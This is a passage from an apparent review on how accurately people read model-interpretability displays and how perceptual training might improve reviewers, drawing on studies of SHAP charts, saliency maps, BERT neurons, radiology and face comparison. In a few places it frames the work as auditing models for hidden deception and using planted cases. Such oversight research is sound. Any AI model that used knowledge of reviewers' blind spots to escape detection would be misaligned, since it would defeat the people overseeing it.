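| Data that may be out of date | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | A request to improve the model using 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Participants did well on the last two problems, but there the question hinted at the difficulty. On the other four, they noticed the fault in only 11 of 44 chances, even though any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more testing counted as noticing it. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

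Some people saw the jump at 38 and accepted it. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average ages in the data, found that they matched the SHAP chart, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. That check could not have exposed the fault, because it used the data that the researchers had altered. The tools' reputation also reassured people. One participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

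The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and tools. For 97 of them, the researchers rearranged the names of the inputs on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but they were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable and no more likely to voice suspicions. Across the whole survey, 18.3% of participants gave the model a low rating for readiness to deploy and 14.2% were neutral, which leaves about two-thirds in favour.

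Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score axis on charts of single predictions, and 1.9% did so on each of the other two types of chart. About half did not understand the scores at all, and often mistook them for the model's predictions. All of them had access to a tutorial, so giving people a written explanation was not enough.

GAM users read values off the charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. People who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, also read the charts more accurately. Those with longer experience were less willing to deploy the model, though a survey cannot show that experience was the reason.

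### Working with and without the tools

The 2020 studies had no group that worked without an interpretability tool, so they could not show whether the charts helped. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added such a group in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. They used the census data again, including the false 38s. In this experiment, 25 participants had an ordinary model and some hints, and could write their own code. The other 94 had GAM charts, SHAP charts, or one of two interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-if Tool.

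All participants answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. People without a tool averaged 59.2% correct and took about 20 minutes. The four groups with tools averaged between 40.9% and 44.2% and took less than five minutes. Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so the groups with tools scored barely above the 40% expected from guessing.

The wrong options show what the researchers thought might mislead people. One question included a chart of how each input contributed to the model's prediction for one person, and asked what the prediction was. The positive contributions outweighed the negative ones, so the correct answer was an income above $50,000. A reader who looked only at the most striking bar, a large negative starting value, would choose the wrong answer. So would a reader who noticed that the person had never married and relied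 on a general belief about marriage and income.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues conclude that people "satisfice", meaning that they stop at the first answer that seems good enough, but their data only partly support this. The published figures imply that people with tools chose a plausible but wrong option in about 43% of their answers. Random choice would have produced 40%, so careless clicking could have led to much the same result. The experiment provides better evidence that ready-made charts did not produce understanding than it does about why they didn't.

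People who used interactive features reported more mental effort than those who saw fixed charts, and they were no more accurate. People who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were less likely to choose the answer that the chart made look obvious, but the measures of experience explained only about 9% of the variation in those choices.

### Inferring what a display does not contain

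A reader of a SHAP chart may go wrong because the chart itself only approximates the model. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, avoided this problem by using two kinds of model simple enough to explain exactly, a decision tree and a logistic regression. They recruited 200 people in the UK through an online platform, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. Each person saw four kinds of explanation for predictions of disease risk:

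- the structure of the model itself, as a tree or an equation;
- a bar chart ranking the inputs by their overall importance;
- a map of how one person's prediction would change as two inputs varied;
- a counterfactual, which is the smallest change that would have altered one person's prediction.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the statements could be judged true or false from the explanation. For example, the bar chart ranked body mass index and insulin by importance but did not show whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk. The correct answer to whether increasing both would raise the risk was therefore "impossible to infer".

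| Explanation | Correct on what it stated | Correct on what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two inputs | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model structure | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are derived from the regression results that Xuan and colleagues published. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so readers did worse than chance on the missing information for three of the four explanations. They tended to draw a definite conclusion where the explanation gave no basis for one.

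Xuan and colleagues also argue that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more readily people misread it. This claim is less well supported. The importance chart and the map were easier to understand than the model's structure, but readers did not overreach significantly more with them. The only significant difference from the model's structure was that readers overreached less with the counterfactual. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been more tempting than others. Participants who understood more of the stated information were neither significantly better nor significantly worse at recognising what was missing.

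The finding that people draw conclusions an explanation doesn't support is stronger. Every explanation in the study was accurate, so this finding concerns readers rather than tools. It suggests that tests for reviewers should include questions where the correct response is that the display doesn't show the answer. A test without such questions would have rated the readers of the map as highly competent.

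### Faulty explanations that changed little

If readers use an explanation to judge a model, a nonsensical explanation should make them trust the model less. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this in a randomised trial with 1,058 people recruited online, who guessed the ages of people in photographs. Some guessed alone, and others first saw a model's guess, with or without a saliency map. Every model guess shown came from the same fairly accurate model, but the maps differed. Sound maps came from that model and mostly highlighted the eyes, facial lines, and the areas around the mouth and nose. Spurious maps came from a second model trained on pictures whose backgrounds gave away the age. Random maps highlighted a patch near the edge of the picture, whatever the picture showed.

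People who guessed alone were wrong by 10.0 years on average, and seeing the model's guess reduced the error to 8.4 years. When people also saw a map, the error was 8.0 years for sound maps, 8.5 for spurious maps and 8.7 for random ones, but none of the differences between maps was statistically significant. Chu and colleagues also measured trust by how close each person's guess came to the model's, and the maps did not significantly change it.

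The trial does not rule out small effects. With about 83 people in each group, it had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference in the size of people's errors, but the errors with sound and random maps differed by only 0.7 years. The estimates for trust are also consistent with random maps having moved people's guesses up to 1.5 years further from the model's.

Participants were later asked whether the explanations were easy to understand and seemed reasonable. They gave sound maps 5.37 out of 7, spurious maps 5.05 and random maps 4.71. This was a poor question because an explanation can be easy to understand without being reasonable, as when a map highlights a patch of wall. The written comments are more informative. One participant thought the model had done badly at recognising the face but followed its guesses anyway because the ages sounded mostly right. This did no harm in the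 trial, because the model was good and the map didn't describe it. But an auditor who noticed a fault and ignored it in the same way could approve a model that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons.

Chu and colleagues gave people only a short guide to the maps, and they acknowledge that extensive training might have changed the result.

Nonsensical explanations are useful as a control. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people online to choose the more accurate of two models that predicted Airbnb prices. Each person made ten choices, using bar charts meant to show how much each input mattered. For one group, the researchers drew the bars at random, so the group should have been right half the time. It was right 49.5% of the time when the listings had 19 numerical inputs, but 60.2% of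 the time when the researchers added eight more inputs.

This is probably because people looked at each model's error, which was also on the screen, although the instructions told them not to rely on it. Choosing the model with the lower displayed error was right in five of the ten examples in the first version and six of the ten in the second. With SHAP charts, people answered 69.5% of questions correctly in the second version, almost 20 points better than guessing but only about 9 points better than with random bars. In the first version, the gain over random bars was about 3 points. With charts from ridge regression, one of the simpler methods, people did worse than with random bars in the second version, at 46.7%.

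### A concept that changed with the text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) examined whether individual neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018, had meanings that people could recognise. A neuron here is one number in an activation. Of the older studies, this one is the closest to today's feature dashboards, since the reader names each neuron from the examples that activate it most strongly.

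A neuron in BERT's last layer could appear to stand for a single, simple concept in one collection of text and for a different concept in another. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes these concepts as "entirely unrelated". A broader label would therefore not have solved the problem here, although it did for the invented numbered-list feature.

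A reader who named such a neuron from one collection would have seen a real pattern in the sentences, but the pattern was partly a feature of that collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish directions in the activations that match a concept within one dataset from those that match a concept in general, and recommend that researchers use several datasets. Studying the original examples for longer would not reveal which kind of direction a neuron represents.

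Later work has considered the problem but not settled it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why its results might avoid the illusion. It studied neurons that each predict one particular next word, and such neurons are more likely to behave consistently. Each set of examples also came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. But the paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text, and it did not study weaker activations. Mixing sources is also a weaker check than looking at each source separately, because one kind of text can dominate a mixed list.

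Paulo and colleagues found that labels for sparse autoencoder features predict weaker activations badly when they are based on the strongest examples, which suggests a similar danger. But a language model wrote those labels, so the experiment doesn't show how often people make the mistake.

### Five errors and their likely causes

The studies suggest five errors that training would have to correct. The remedy for each depends on whether readers lack knowledge, miss something on the page, or see it and draw the wrong conclusion.

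| Error | Likely main cause | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a pattern from the strongest examples alone | Missing knowledge | To know how the tool chose the examples |
| Taking correlation for cause | Poor inference | To ask what intervention would test the claim |
| Generalising from one prompt | Poor inference, sometimes missing knowledge | To know which cases the display covers |
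| Accepting what fits a prior belief | Poor inference | A rival explanation and a way to test it |
| Confidence without accuracy | Poor inference about one's own understanding | Feedback on earlier answers |

This classification is tentative because none of the experiments set out to separate the three causes. For example, seven of the eleven data scientists did not question the jump at age 38, but the count doesn't show how many overlooked it, how many misunderstood the scale, and how many saw it and explained it away. A tester could find out by asking each person to explain the scale, point to anything unusual, and then say what follows from it.

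Some people overlooked visual details in the charts, though this isn't the main cause of any error in the table. SHAP and GAM charts sometimes had different axis ranges, and many of the eleven data scientists didn't notice, so they misjudged how much each input had contributed. Practice at looking at charts carefully would probably help with such mistakes, but it wouldn't help people who don't know what the axis measures.

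The evidence for the second error is mostly anecdotal. One survey participant approved of the model because it "correctly considers widowed people to be more likely to earn more", and explained that widowed people inherit assets. The chart showed only how marital status had contributed to the model's prediction, which is not evidence that widowhood raises income or that inheritance is the reason. A reviewer who sees "steward" in a logit lens and concludes that a stereotype produced the answer is making a similar unsupported inference, but none of these experiments measured how often readers do this.

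People seem to resist generalising better when the sample is visibly small. Eight of the eleven data scientists recognised that 20 misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model. But readers in Xuan and colleagues' study went wrong when they had to notice a limit on what the explanation covered, for instance that the importance chart described the whole model and not its treatment of one person. An attribution graph poses the same difficulty because it covers a single prompt but may contain hundreds of connections and look like a large body of evidence.

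Prior beliefs can make even a false display convincing. One person whose chart had mislabeled inputs still found a sensible story in it, in which college education, full-time work, marriage and being white pointed to a high income. That story fits common beliefs about American incomes, so the person could have reached it without the chart. But beliefs can also help people notice faults. Someone who knows that income doesn't leap at 38 has a reason to investigate a chart that shows such a leap. It helps reviewers to look for evidence against a reading, whether or not it sounds right.

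In the 2020 survey, people who were more confident that they understood the charts read them more accurately (correlation 0.49), but in the 2024 experiment, people who were more confident in their answers were less accurate (correlation −0.25). Much of this difference is probably due to the questions. Survey participants had to read off what a chart showed, such as which input ranked third, whereas participants in the experiment had to draw conclusions about the data and the model.

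Xuan and colleagues found that participants who were right about what an explanation stated were more confident than those who were wrong. When the same participants were asked about information the explanation left out, those who were wrong were more confident, and the difference was significant for the importance chart and the model's structure. People may be able to tell whether they have read a chart correctly but not whether it supports their conclusion.

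The 2024 experiment's negative correlation between confidence and accuracy was calculated across all five groups, so it may reflect differences between them. The people without tools were more accurate and less confident, which could produce a negative correlation overall even if confidence and accuracy were unrelated within each group.

Researchers have only partly retested these findings for newer tools. The 2024 experiment repeated the census task with the same kinds of chart, and Colin and colleagues' 2026 study of vision models again found that people's confidence was a weak guide to how well they read the explanations. Neither these studies nor the experiments by Xuan, Chu, Dinu and their colleagues gave people a language model's feature dashboard or attribution graph to read, so the older figures can't be used to work out how often reviewers of those displays make each of the five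 errors.

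## How perceptual and skill learning work

Practice can correct only some of the mistakes described so far, most clearly those where a reviewer overlooks something on the page. Perceptual learning is a lasting improvement through practice in picking out the information in a display that matters for a task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* distinguishes it from learned inference, in which a person perceives the same thing as before but draws a better conclusion.

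Research on the subject began with two experiments, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In 1858, Alfred Volkmann measured how well people could learn to tell apart two points of contact on the skin. In 1897, William Bryan and Noble Harter studied telegraph operators learning to understand code. Reading a dashboard is much more like the operators' task, but none of the experiments in this section used an interpretability tool, so they apply to reviewers only by analogy.

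### Gibson's account of what people learn

In her 1969 book *Principles of Perceptual Learning and Development*, the American psychologist Eleanor Gibson argued that the information is already in what people sense, and that they learn to detect more of it. The traditional view was that the senses deliver poor information, which people learn to enrich with guesses and associations. *Learning to Perceive or Perceiving to Learn?*, by Adolph and Kretch, illustrates Gibson's view with wine. A novice can tell only red from white, while a connoisseur has learned to taste differences between grapes and regions that were always in the wine.

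In her early work, Gibson thought that people mainly learn "distinctive features", the smallest set of contrasts that separates one kind of thing from another. (These features are properties of what a person perceives, not directions in a model's activations.) A child learning to read has to notice whether a letter has curves or straight lines and which way it faces, but can ignore its colour and size. Much of the learning is therefore finding out what to ignore. In the invented dashboard, legal vocabulary fills most of the page, and a practised reader would have to look past it to the highlighted numbers.

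Gibson later called her emphasis on distinctive features "premature" and blamed it on having started from static displays. She came to put more weight on exploration, in which people act on things and watch what changes and what stays the same. Studying the page could suggest that the invented feature responded to numbering, but the reviewer settled the question through exploration, by deleting the clause numbers and watching the activation drop. Training that used only pictures of dashboards would give reviewers no practice at this kind of test.

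### Discovery and fluency

Kellman and Massey (2013), in *Perceptual Learning, Cognition, and Expertise*, divide the effects of practice into discovery and fluency, a distinction that Philip Kellman proposed in 2002 and developed with Patrick Garrigan. Discovery means finding out which information and relations matter for the task, as when a reviewer realises that the position of the highlight matters. Fluency means extracting that information faster and with less effort, as when the same reviewer later sees the pattern at a glance instead of checking fifteen excerpts one by one.

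The speed-up comes partly from faster perception, not only from faster button presses. *Visual discrimination training increases the speed stimulus processing* reports an experiment in which people practised telling apart Kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese. After training, they began extracting information from each character earlier and did so faster, and the training also helped them with new characters.

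Fluency may make further discoveries possible. The telegraph operators Bryan and Harter studied reached plateaus where more practice seemed to achieve nothing, and then improved again. Bryan and Harter proposed that receiving the code took less and less attention during a plateau, which eventually freed the operators to notice more complex patterns. If reviewers learn the same way, a trainer who tracked only accuracy might end the training too early. Falling response times could show that reviewers were still learning.

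### What short trials teach that rules do not

Most adults can tell a cat from a dog but would struggle to write rules that let someone else do it. Colour and size aren't enough, since a small black dog can be closer in both to a large black cat than to a white poodle. Children learn the difference by seeing varied examples and hearing someone name them.

People can follow an easily stated rule without seeing what it refers to. Kellman and Massey describe a question from a US national test that shows a toothpick beside a ruler broken off at the 7-inch mark. The toothpick runs from 8 to 10½, so it is 2½ inches long, but only 20% of fourth-graders and 58% of eighth-graders got this right. Many answered 10½, apparently because they read the number at the right-hand end, as they would with an intact ruler. Others answered 3½, probably because they counted the marks. Students who made either mistake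 did not see an inch as the distance between two marks, and repeating the rule for using a ruler would not have helped them see it.

As an alternative, Kellman and Massey used short trials in which a ball rolls along a ruler and the pupil works out how far it went or where it stopped. The rulers and directions vary, and the pupil gets immediate feedback. The 63 sixth-graders who used the program improved substantially and still had their gains four months later. But the comparison group was older pupils who got no extra practice, so the study doesn't show that the trials worked better than spending the same time on explanations. Kellman and Massey also disclose a patent on parts of the method.

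Their account of why such trials work is still plausible. On each trial, the learner commits to an answer and finds out whether it was right while the example is still in view. Over many varied examples, a cue that only happened to accompany the right answer stops predicting it, and the learner can drop it.

This depends on choosing examples that separate the cues. Suppose reviewers practise with the invented dashboard by predicting whether new texts will activate the feature. If every text is either a lease with numbered clauses or a page from a novel, a reviewer who looks only for legal language will get everything right and learn nothing. A better set would have equal numbers of four kinds of text:

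- leases with numbered clauses;
- leases without the numbers;
- recipes with numbered steps;
- recipes written as paragraphs.

Looking for legal language now gives the right answer only half the time, while looking for numbering always works.

Practice also needs a steady supply of new items, because people partly learn the particular items they practise on. In *The Rapid Emergence of Stimulus Specific Perceptual Learning* (2012), Hussain, McGraw and colleagues had people practise identifying faces, and accuracy fell when those people saw new faces the next day. The drop was the same whether they had practised for 105 trials or 840. Even after a short course, a reviewer's score on familiar dashboards could therefore overstate what they have learned.

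### From following rules to automatic skill

Beginners apply rules deliberately, one step at a time. Kellman and Massey found that students halfway through a first algebra course solved equations such as x + 4 = 12 correctly about 80% of the time but took an average of 28 seconds. They knew what to do but could not yet see the answer as an experienced person does. With enough practice, such a skill becomes automatic, meaning it takes little or no attention.

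Reviewers don't necessarily improve in this way by doing more ordinary work. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson used the term deliberate practice for repeated work, with feedback, on tasks chosen to correct particular weaknesses. A reviewer who often mistakes formatting for subject matter would practise on features where formatting and subject matter suggest different answers, instead of reading whichever dashboard came next.

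Automatic skill can be hard to explain, which is a drawback for people who must justify their conclusions. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses who could recognise dangerous infections in newborn babies before blood tests detected them, but who could not at first say how. Researchers had to question them about specific incidents to identify the signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature. An auditor who senses deception in a set of descriptions but can't say why would need similar questioning before anyone else could check the finding.

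Expertise can also create blind spots. Experienced radiologists look mainly at the relevant parts of an image, which makes them efficient but can make them miss unexpected findings (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019, *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*). Another risk is the Einstellung effect, in which a first idea blocks a better one (*Psychological perspectives on expertise*). Writing down an alternative interpretation early might help fluent reviewers avoid this effect, but the habit takes effort and could fade as reading gets easier.

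### How quickly people improve

People usually improve a lot at first and then more slowly. A common way to describe this is a power curve, in which error falls as the amount of practice raised to a negative power. For example, if reviewers start with 40% error after one block of practice and the power is −0.3:

error after n blocks = 40% × n^(−0.3)

Error is then about 20% after ten blocks and 10% after a hundred, so each halving of the error rate takes ten times as much total practice. If a block contained 20 dashboards, reviewers would reach 20% error after 200 dashboards and 10% after 2,000.

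On an exponential curve, by contrast, each block removes the same proportion of the error that practice can still remove. The choice between the two curves greatly affects a training plan. All three curves in this table start at 40% error and reach 20% after ten blocks, but one of the exponential curves never falls below 15%.

| Blocks of practice | Power curve | Exponential, no minimum | Exponential, 15% minimum |
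|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 16% | 9% | 16% |
| 100 | 10% | less than 0.1% | 15% |

A trainer who stopped after 20 blocks could not tell whether error was following the power curve or the exponential curve, which levels off at a minimum. Another 80 blocks would remove more than a third of the remaining error if it followed the power curve, but almost none if it followed the exponential curve, in which case the trainer would do better to change the training or the tool.

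Early research favoured the power curve, but Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, attribute this to averaging across people. Suppose two people both start at 40% error, and one halves it every two blocks while the other takes 20 blocks to do so. Their average error falls to about 15% after ten blocks and 10% after twenty. The group's improvement seems to slow sharply, as on a power curve, although each person keeps improving at a constant proportional rate. Evans and colleagues found that a delayed exponential curve, which allows for a slow start, best fitted individuals' data in a clear majority of the task types they examined.

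Anderson (1999) cites an argument that the power curve is at best approximate when people switch methods while learning. A reviewer who realises that the highlighted token matters more than the topic might improve in a single jump, so trainers should plot each reviewer's progress separately. The dispute also concerns response times, so neither curve can safely be used to predict how reviewers' errors will fall.

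### When intuition deserves trust

Practice can make people faster and more confident without making them accurate. Daniel Kahneman, known for studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, known for studying skilled firefighters, expected to disagree about whether to trust experts' intuition, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain regular cues to the right answer, and people must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

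People can learn from cues that aren't fully reliable. Poker players can learn which bets are favourable even though good bets often lose. By contrast, people who forecast political events many years ahead have almost no usable cues, and long experience doesn't help them. Where cues exist but are weak, a simple formula often does better than a person because it applies them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas were more accurate than human judges in 63, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8.

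Misleading feedback can be worse than none. An early 20th-century physician believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Kahneman and Klein also warn against using confidence to judge whether an intuition is sound. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

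### Whether interpretability work meets the conditions

Some interpretability tools give readers regular cues to learn from. The excerpts on a feature's dashboard help readers predict which other texts will activate the feature, and repetition across neighbouring tokens helps them judge a natural language autoencoder's statements. Readers can learn much less from a circuit that changes almost completely when the analyst adjusts two settings.

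Feedback is the larger problem. Features often have no known true meaning, so nobody can tell a reviewer whether "legal contracts" was the right label. If a reviewer concludes that a model is hiding something, evidence for or against that conclusion may take months to appear, or may never appear. The feedback reviewers can easily get may also mislead them. Someone who checks the label "legal contracts" on more contracts will see the feature keep activating even if the label is too narrow, much as the physician kept seeing more typhoid.

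The strongest theoretical objection to training reviewers by practice alone is that years of reading dashboards could produce people who work quickly, agree with one another and feel confident, but are often wrong.

Even when nobody knows what a feature means, trainers may be able to give feedback by asking questions with checkable answers. A trainer can record whether the feature activates on a new text, ask the reviewer to predict the result, and reveal it within seconds. Interventions allow the same exercise for causal claims, with the reviewer predicting how altering an activation will change the output before seeing the result. With planted cases, trainers can also give feedback on conclusions about the model as a whole.

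These exercises meet the feedback condition only for the questions they include. Reviewers might learn to recognise planted problems by traces the testers left in making them, and real problems may lack those traces. Skill can also be uneven within a single job. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and give the example of auditors who are good with hard figures, such as money owed by customers, but may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, a reviewer who gets excellent feedback on features for numbering and punctuation could become overconfident about features for deception, where good feedback is much harder to provide.

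### The perceptual and inferential parts of reading a dashboard

The theory of perceptual learning covers some of what a dashboard reader does much better than the rest.

| Part of the task | Mainly | How well the theory covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting what the excerpts have in common | Perceptual | Well, if the pattern is visible in the text |
| Noticing exceptions and near misses | Perceptual | Well, if practice includes them |
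| Choosing a test that separates rival readings | Inferential | Only in recognising when a test is needed |
| Limiting the claim to what the evidence supports | Inferential | Only in recognising familiar kinds of overreach |

Reviewers can see clause numbers on the page, but they have to understand the excerpts to spot a pattern such as "promises the speaker doesn't intend to keep". Kellman and Massey argue that perceptual learning extends to abstract relations, including those in algebra, but concede that in such complex subjects it is hard to attribute improvement to perceptual learning alone. So when a feature's meaning is abstract, even spotting the pattern may depend partly on reasoning and knowledge.

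Recognition also plays some part in inference. Kellman and Massey point out that people can't use a fact or procedure effectively unless they recognise the situations it applies to. A reviewer may know that only an intervention can show what a feature causes, yet fail to notice that the sentence "this feature makes the model write lists" is a causal claim. Reviewers could use short trials to practise sorting claims that need an intervention from claims that don't. They would still need knowledge and reasoning to design the intervention and interpret its result.

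Trainers could classify a reviewer's errors to find out which part of the task the reviewer needs to practise. Waite and colleagues describe a scheme that uses eye tracking to sort the abnormalities radiologists miss into three groups: those they never looked at directly, those they looked at too briefly to recognise (less than half a second to a second, depending on the type of image), and those they looked at for long enough but dismissed. Similarly, a reviewer who never looks at the clause numbers needs different help from one who studies them and still writes "legal contracts".

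Looking in the right places is not enough, however. Waite and colleagues discuss a study of radiographers, who take X-rays but don't diagnose from them. The radiographers had more than ten years' experience of checking the technical quality of images, and they viewed chest X-rays in much the same way as senior radiologists, but their diagnoses were less accurate.

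## Training trials in medicine, forensic comparison and security screening

People learning to read X-rays, compare faces or search luggage can practise on cases whose answers are known. For example, a surgeon may have confirmed the fracture, or the researchers may know who is in each photograph. Researchers can therefore train people and then measure how well they read new cases. None of the trials in this section involved an interpretability tool.

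### Novices and medical images

Four trials show what people with no medical training can learn from a few hundred practice items. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, had people judge whether a hip was broken. Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, had them find tumours. Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, had them grade liver fat in ultrasound images on a scale from 1 to 7. DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, taught them to classify images of skin tissue as normal or as one of four kinds of disease.

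| Images | Novices | Practice | Results on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip X-rays | 142, in six groups | 200 to 1,280 trials | About 90% correct after the longest training (experts: 94%) |
| Chest X-rays | 60 | 720 trials over four days | d-prime rose from about 0 to 0.8 |
| Liver ultrasound | 90 | 400 trials in four sessions, about an hour in all | Average error fell from 1.9 grades to 1.2 (experts: 0.75) |
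| Skin tissue | 20 | About 315 trials in 45 minutes | 42% correct, where guessing gives 20% |

The hip percentages come from Marris and colleagues' account of that trial. In two of the other hip groups, people averaged 56% before training.

All four trials gave feedback after every practice answer. None included a group that took the tests without practising, so it is harder to tell how much of the gain came from practice. Chen and colleagues found that novices kept improving during the final test without being told the answers. Participants took the final test soon after their last practice session, so the trials don't show how much they would remember a month later.

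Sha and colleagues set the hardest test for beginners, who at first could not tell chest X-rays with tumours from normal ones at all. In each practice trial, people saw one of each side by side, chose the one with the tumour, and then clicked on where they thought it was. After each step, the screen showed the right answer. The final d-prime of 0.8 would give an unbiased reader about 66% correct on an even mix of normal and abnormal images. People learned nothing measurable about the faintest tumours, which they flagged 41% of the time, exactly as often as they flagged normal images. They flagged the most obvious tumours 66% of the time. (These rates imply a d-prime well below 0.8, perhaps because they include images that people saw only in part.)

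To find out what people had learned, Sha and colleagues tested them on parts of the X-rays. With the tumour removed, people could still pick out many of the abnormal images they had practised on, but not new ones. They had apparently memorised irrelevant details, such as a slightly dark rib cage. People could recognise tumours in new images from a small square containing the tumour and its immediate surroundings, although only 12 people took that test. They therefore probably recognised new tumours by the contrast with the tissue around them.

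Chen and colleagues make the boldest claim, that the most able novices could match certified radiologists after 52 minutes of practice. They compared the five best novices in each of three groups of about 25 with only five radiologists. To avoid choosing people who had just been lucky, they selected the top five on one half of the final test and scored them on the other half. But they also excluded nine people who had stayed at or below 50% correct, which raises the novices' average score. The task was also narrow, since every image showed a hip from the front, facing the same way, and people only had to say whether it was broken.

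The liver task was harder, and novices remained clearly behind the experts. Marris and colleagues asked the experts how they reached their grades and found that they combined pattern recognition with knowledge of how the machine produces an image, which the novices lacked. For example, an expert might first notice from the blood vessels that the operator had set the machine's gain (its amplification of the signal) too high, and then rely on different cues for the rest of the image. A reviewer of attribution graphs needs similar knowledge of how the tool produces a graph, because the pruning threshold affects what a missing connection means.

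The skin-tissue trial used an adaptive module, software that chose each image based on the learner's speed and accuracy so far. The module stopped showing a category once the learner had identified it correctly and quickly three times in a row. After training, DiGirolamo and colleagues flashed images for half a second and asked whether each was normal. The novices reached a d-prime of 1.06 and did about as well on new images as on familiar ones. Even when they said they were guessing, their d-prime was 0.68. Trained pathologists can also judge images from such brief views. Nobody tested the novices before training, so some of their ability may not have come from the module.

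Medical students who used the same module in an earlier trial improved their accuracy by about 13% in roughly 15 minutes. In another trial Chen and colleagues describe, students who practised on 100 skin images, some showing melanoma, reduced their false-alarm rate by 19%.

### Choosing the practice images

Trainers rarely have as many good examples as they would like, so it matters whether they can reuse the ones they have. Sha and colleagues showed one group 30 pairs of images six times a day and another group 60 pairs three times a day. The table shows d-prime on the final test, averaged across the experiments that used each schedule.

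| Practice set | Images people had practised on | New images |
|---|---|---|
| 30 pairs, 24 repetitions in all | 1.29 | 0.79 |
| 60 pairs, 12 repetitions in all | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The smaller set helped people more with the images they had practised on, but set size made no significant difference with new ones. A trainer who tested people only on the practice images would have wrongly concluded that the smaller set was better. Chen and colleagues also found that seeing 320 hip images twice worked as well as seeing 640 once. Neither trial shows how small a set can be before people stop learning anything they can apply to new images.

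In a study by Chen and colleagues, people who practised on hard images did worse on the final test than people who had seen 200 randomly chosen images, even though they had completed more trials. Chen and colleagues had expected people to learn faster from the hard images. The hard set consisted of 62 images that earlier novices had classified correctly between 5% and 75% of the time, each shown four times. The comparison isn't clean, because the hard set also contained far fewer different images, but it suggests that reviewers should not practise only on deceptive dashboards. They may need easy cases to learn what the ordinary pattern looks like before they can recognise an exception.

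Some evidence also suggests that normal images deserve attention. In the skin-tissue trial, people who mastered the normal category after seeing fewer normal images were later better at detecting abnormal ones, at least when they said they knew the answer. The number of abnormal images they had needed did not predict this. The trial had only 20 people and six possible predictors, so the pattern could be a coincidence. Quick learners might instead have been good at both tasks.

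Marris and colleagues compared several ways of presenting the liver images. In one experiment, 71 people saw two livers side by side, were told both grades, and had to match the grades to the livers. Their average error on the final test fell by 0.33 of a grade, compared with 0.69 for the 90 people who had practised giving grades. The most likely reason is that the final test asked for grades, which the first group had never practised giving, though they had also seen fewer images of each liver. This suggests that reviewers should practise giving the kind of answer their work requires, since choosing the better of two labels may not prepare them to write one.

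### Face-comparison courses that didn't work

Passport officers and police often have to decide whether two photographs of strangers show the same person. People typically get 20% to 30% of test pairs wrong, whether or not they do this for a living. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed eleven professional courses and tested four. All participants judged pairs of photographs before and after training.

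| Course | Trainees | Comparison group | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses of one hour each | 60 students | 30 students who took a workplace-safety course | No gain on any of three tests |
| Half a day in person | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | 42 people online who took a course on resolving conflicts | No gain on any of three tests |
| Three days in person | 32 UK police officers and civilian staff | 20 students who took material known not to work | Small gains on two tests, none on realistic casework |

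There is strong evidence that the short courses were ineffective. For the two online courses, the results were between 33 and 111 times more likely if the training had no effect than if it had one. The casework test imitated the comparisons that the three-day course was meant to prepare people for. After the course, the trainees scored 72% on this test and the students scored 71%. Students are not an ideal comparison group for police staff, but Towler and colleagues compared how much each group improved, and the trainees did not improve significantly more.

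The half-day course did not make the trainees more accurate, but 93% of them believed afterwards that it had, whereas only 31% of the people who had studied conflict resolution believed they had improved. A satisfaction survey would therefore have made the course look like a success. The trainees had worked in face comparison for an average of seven years, and about half had already taken a course, but those who had not taken one did not improve either.

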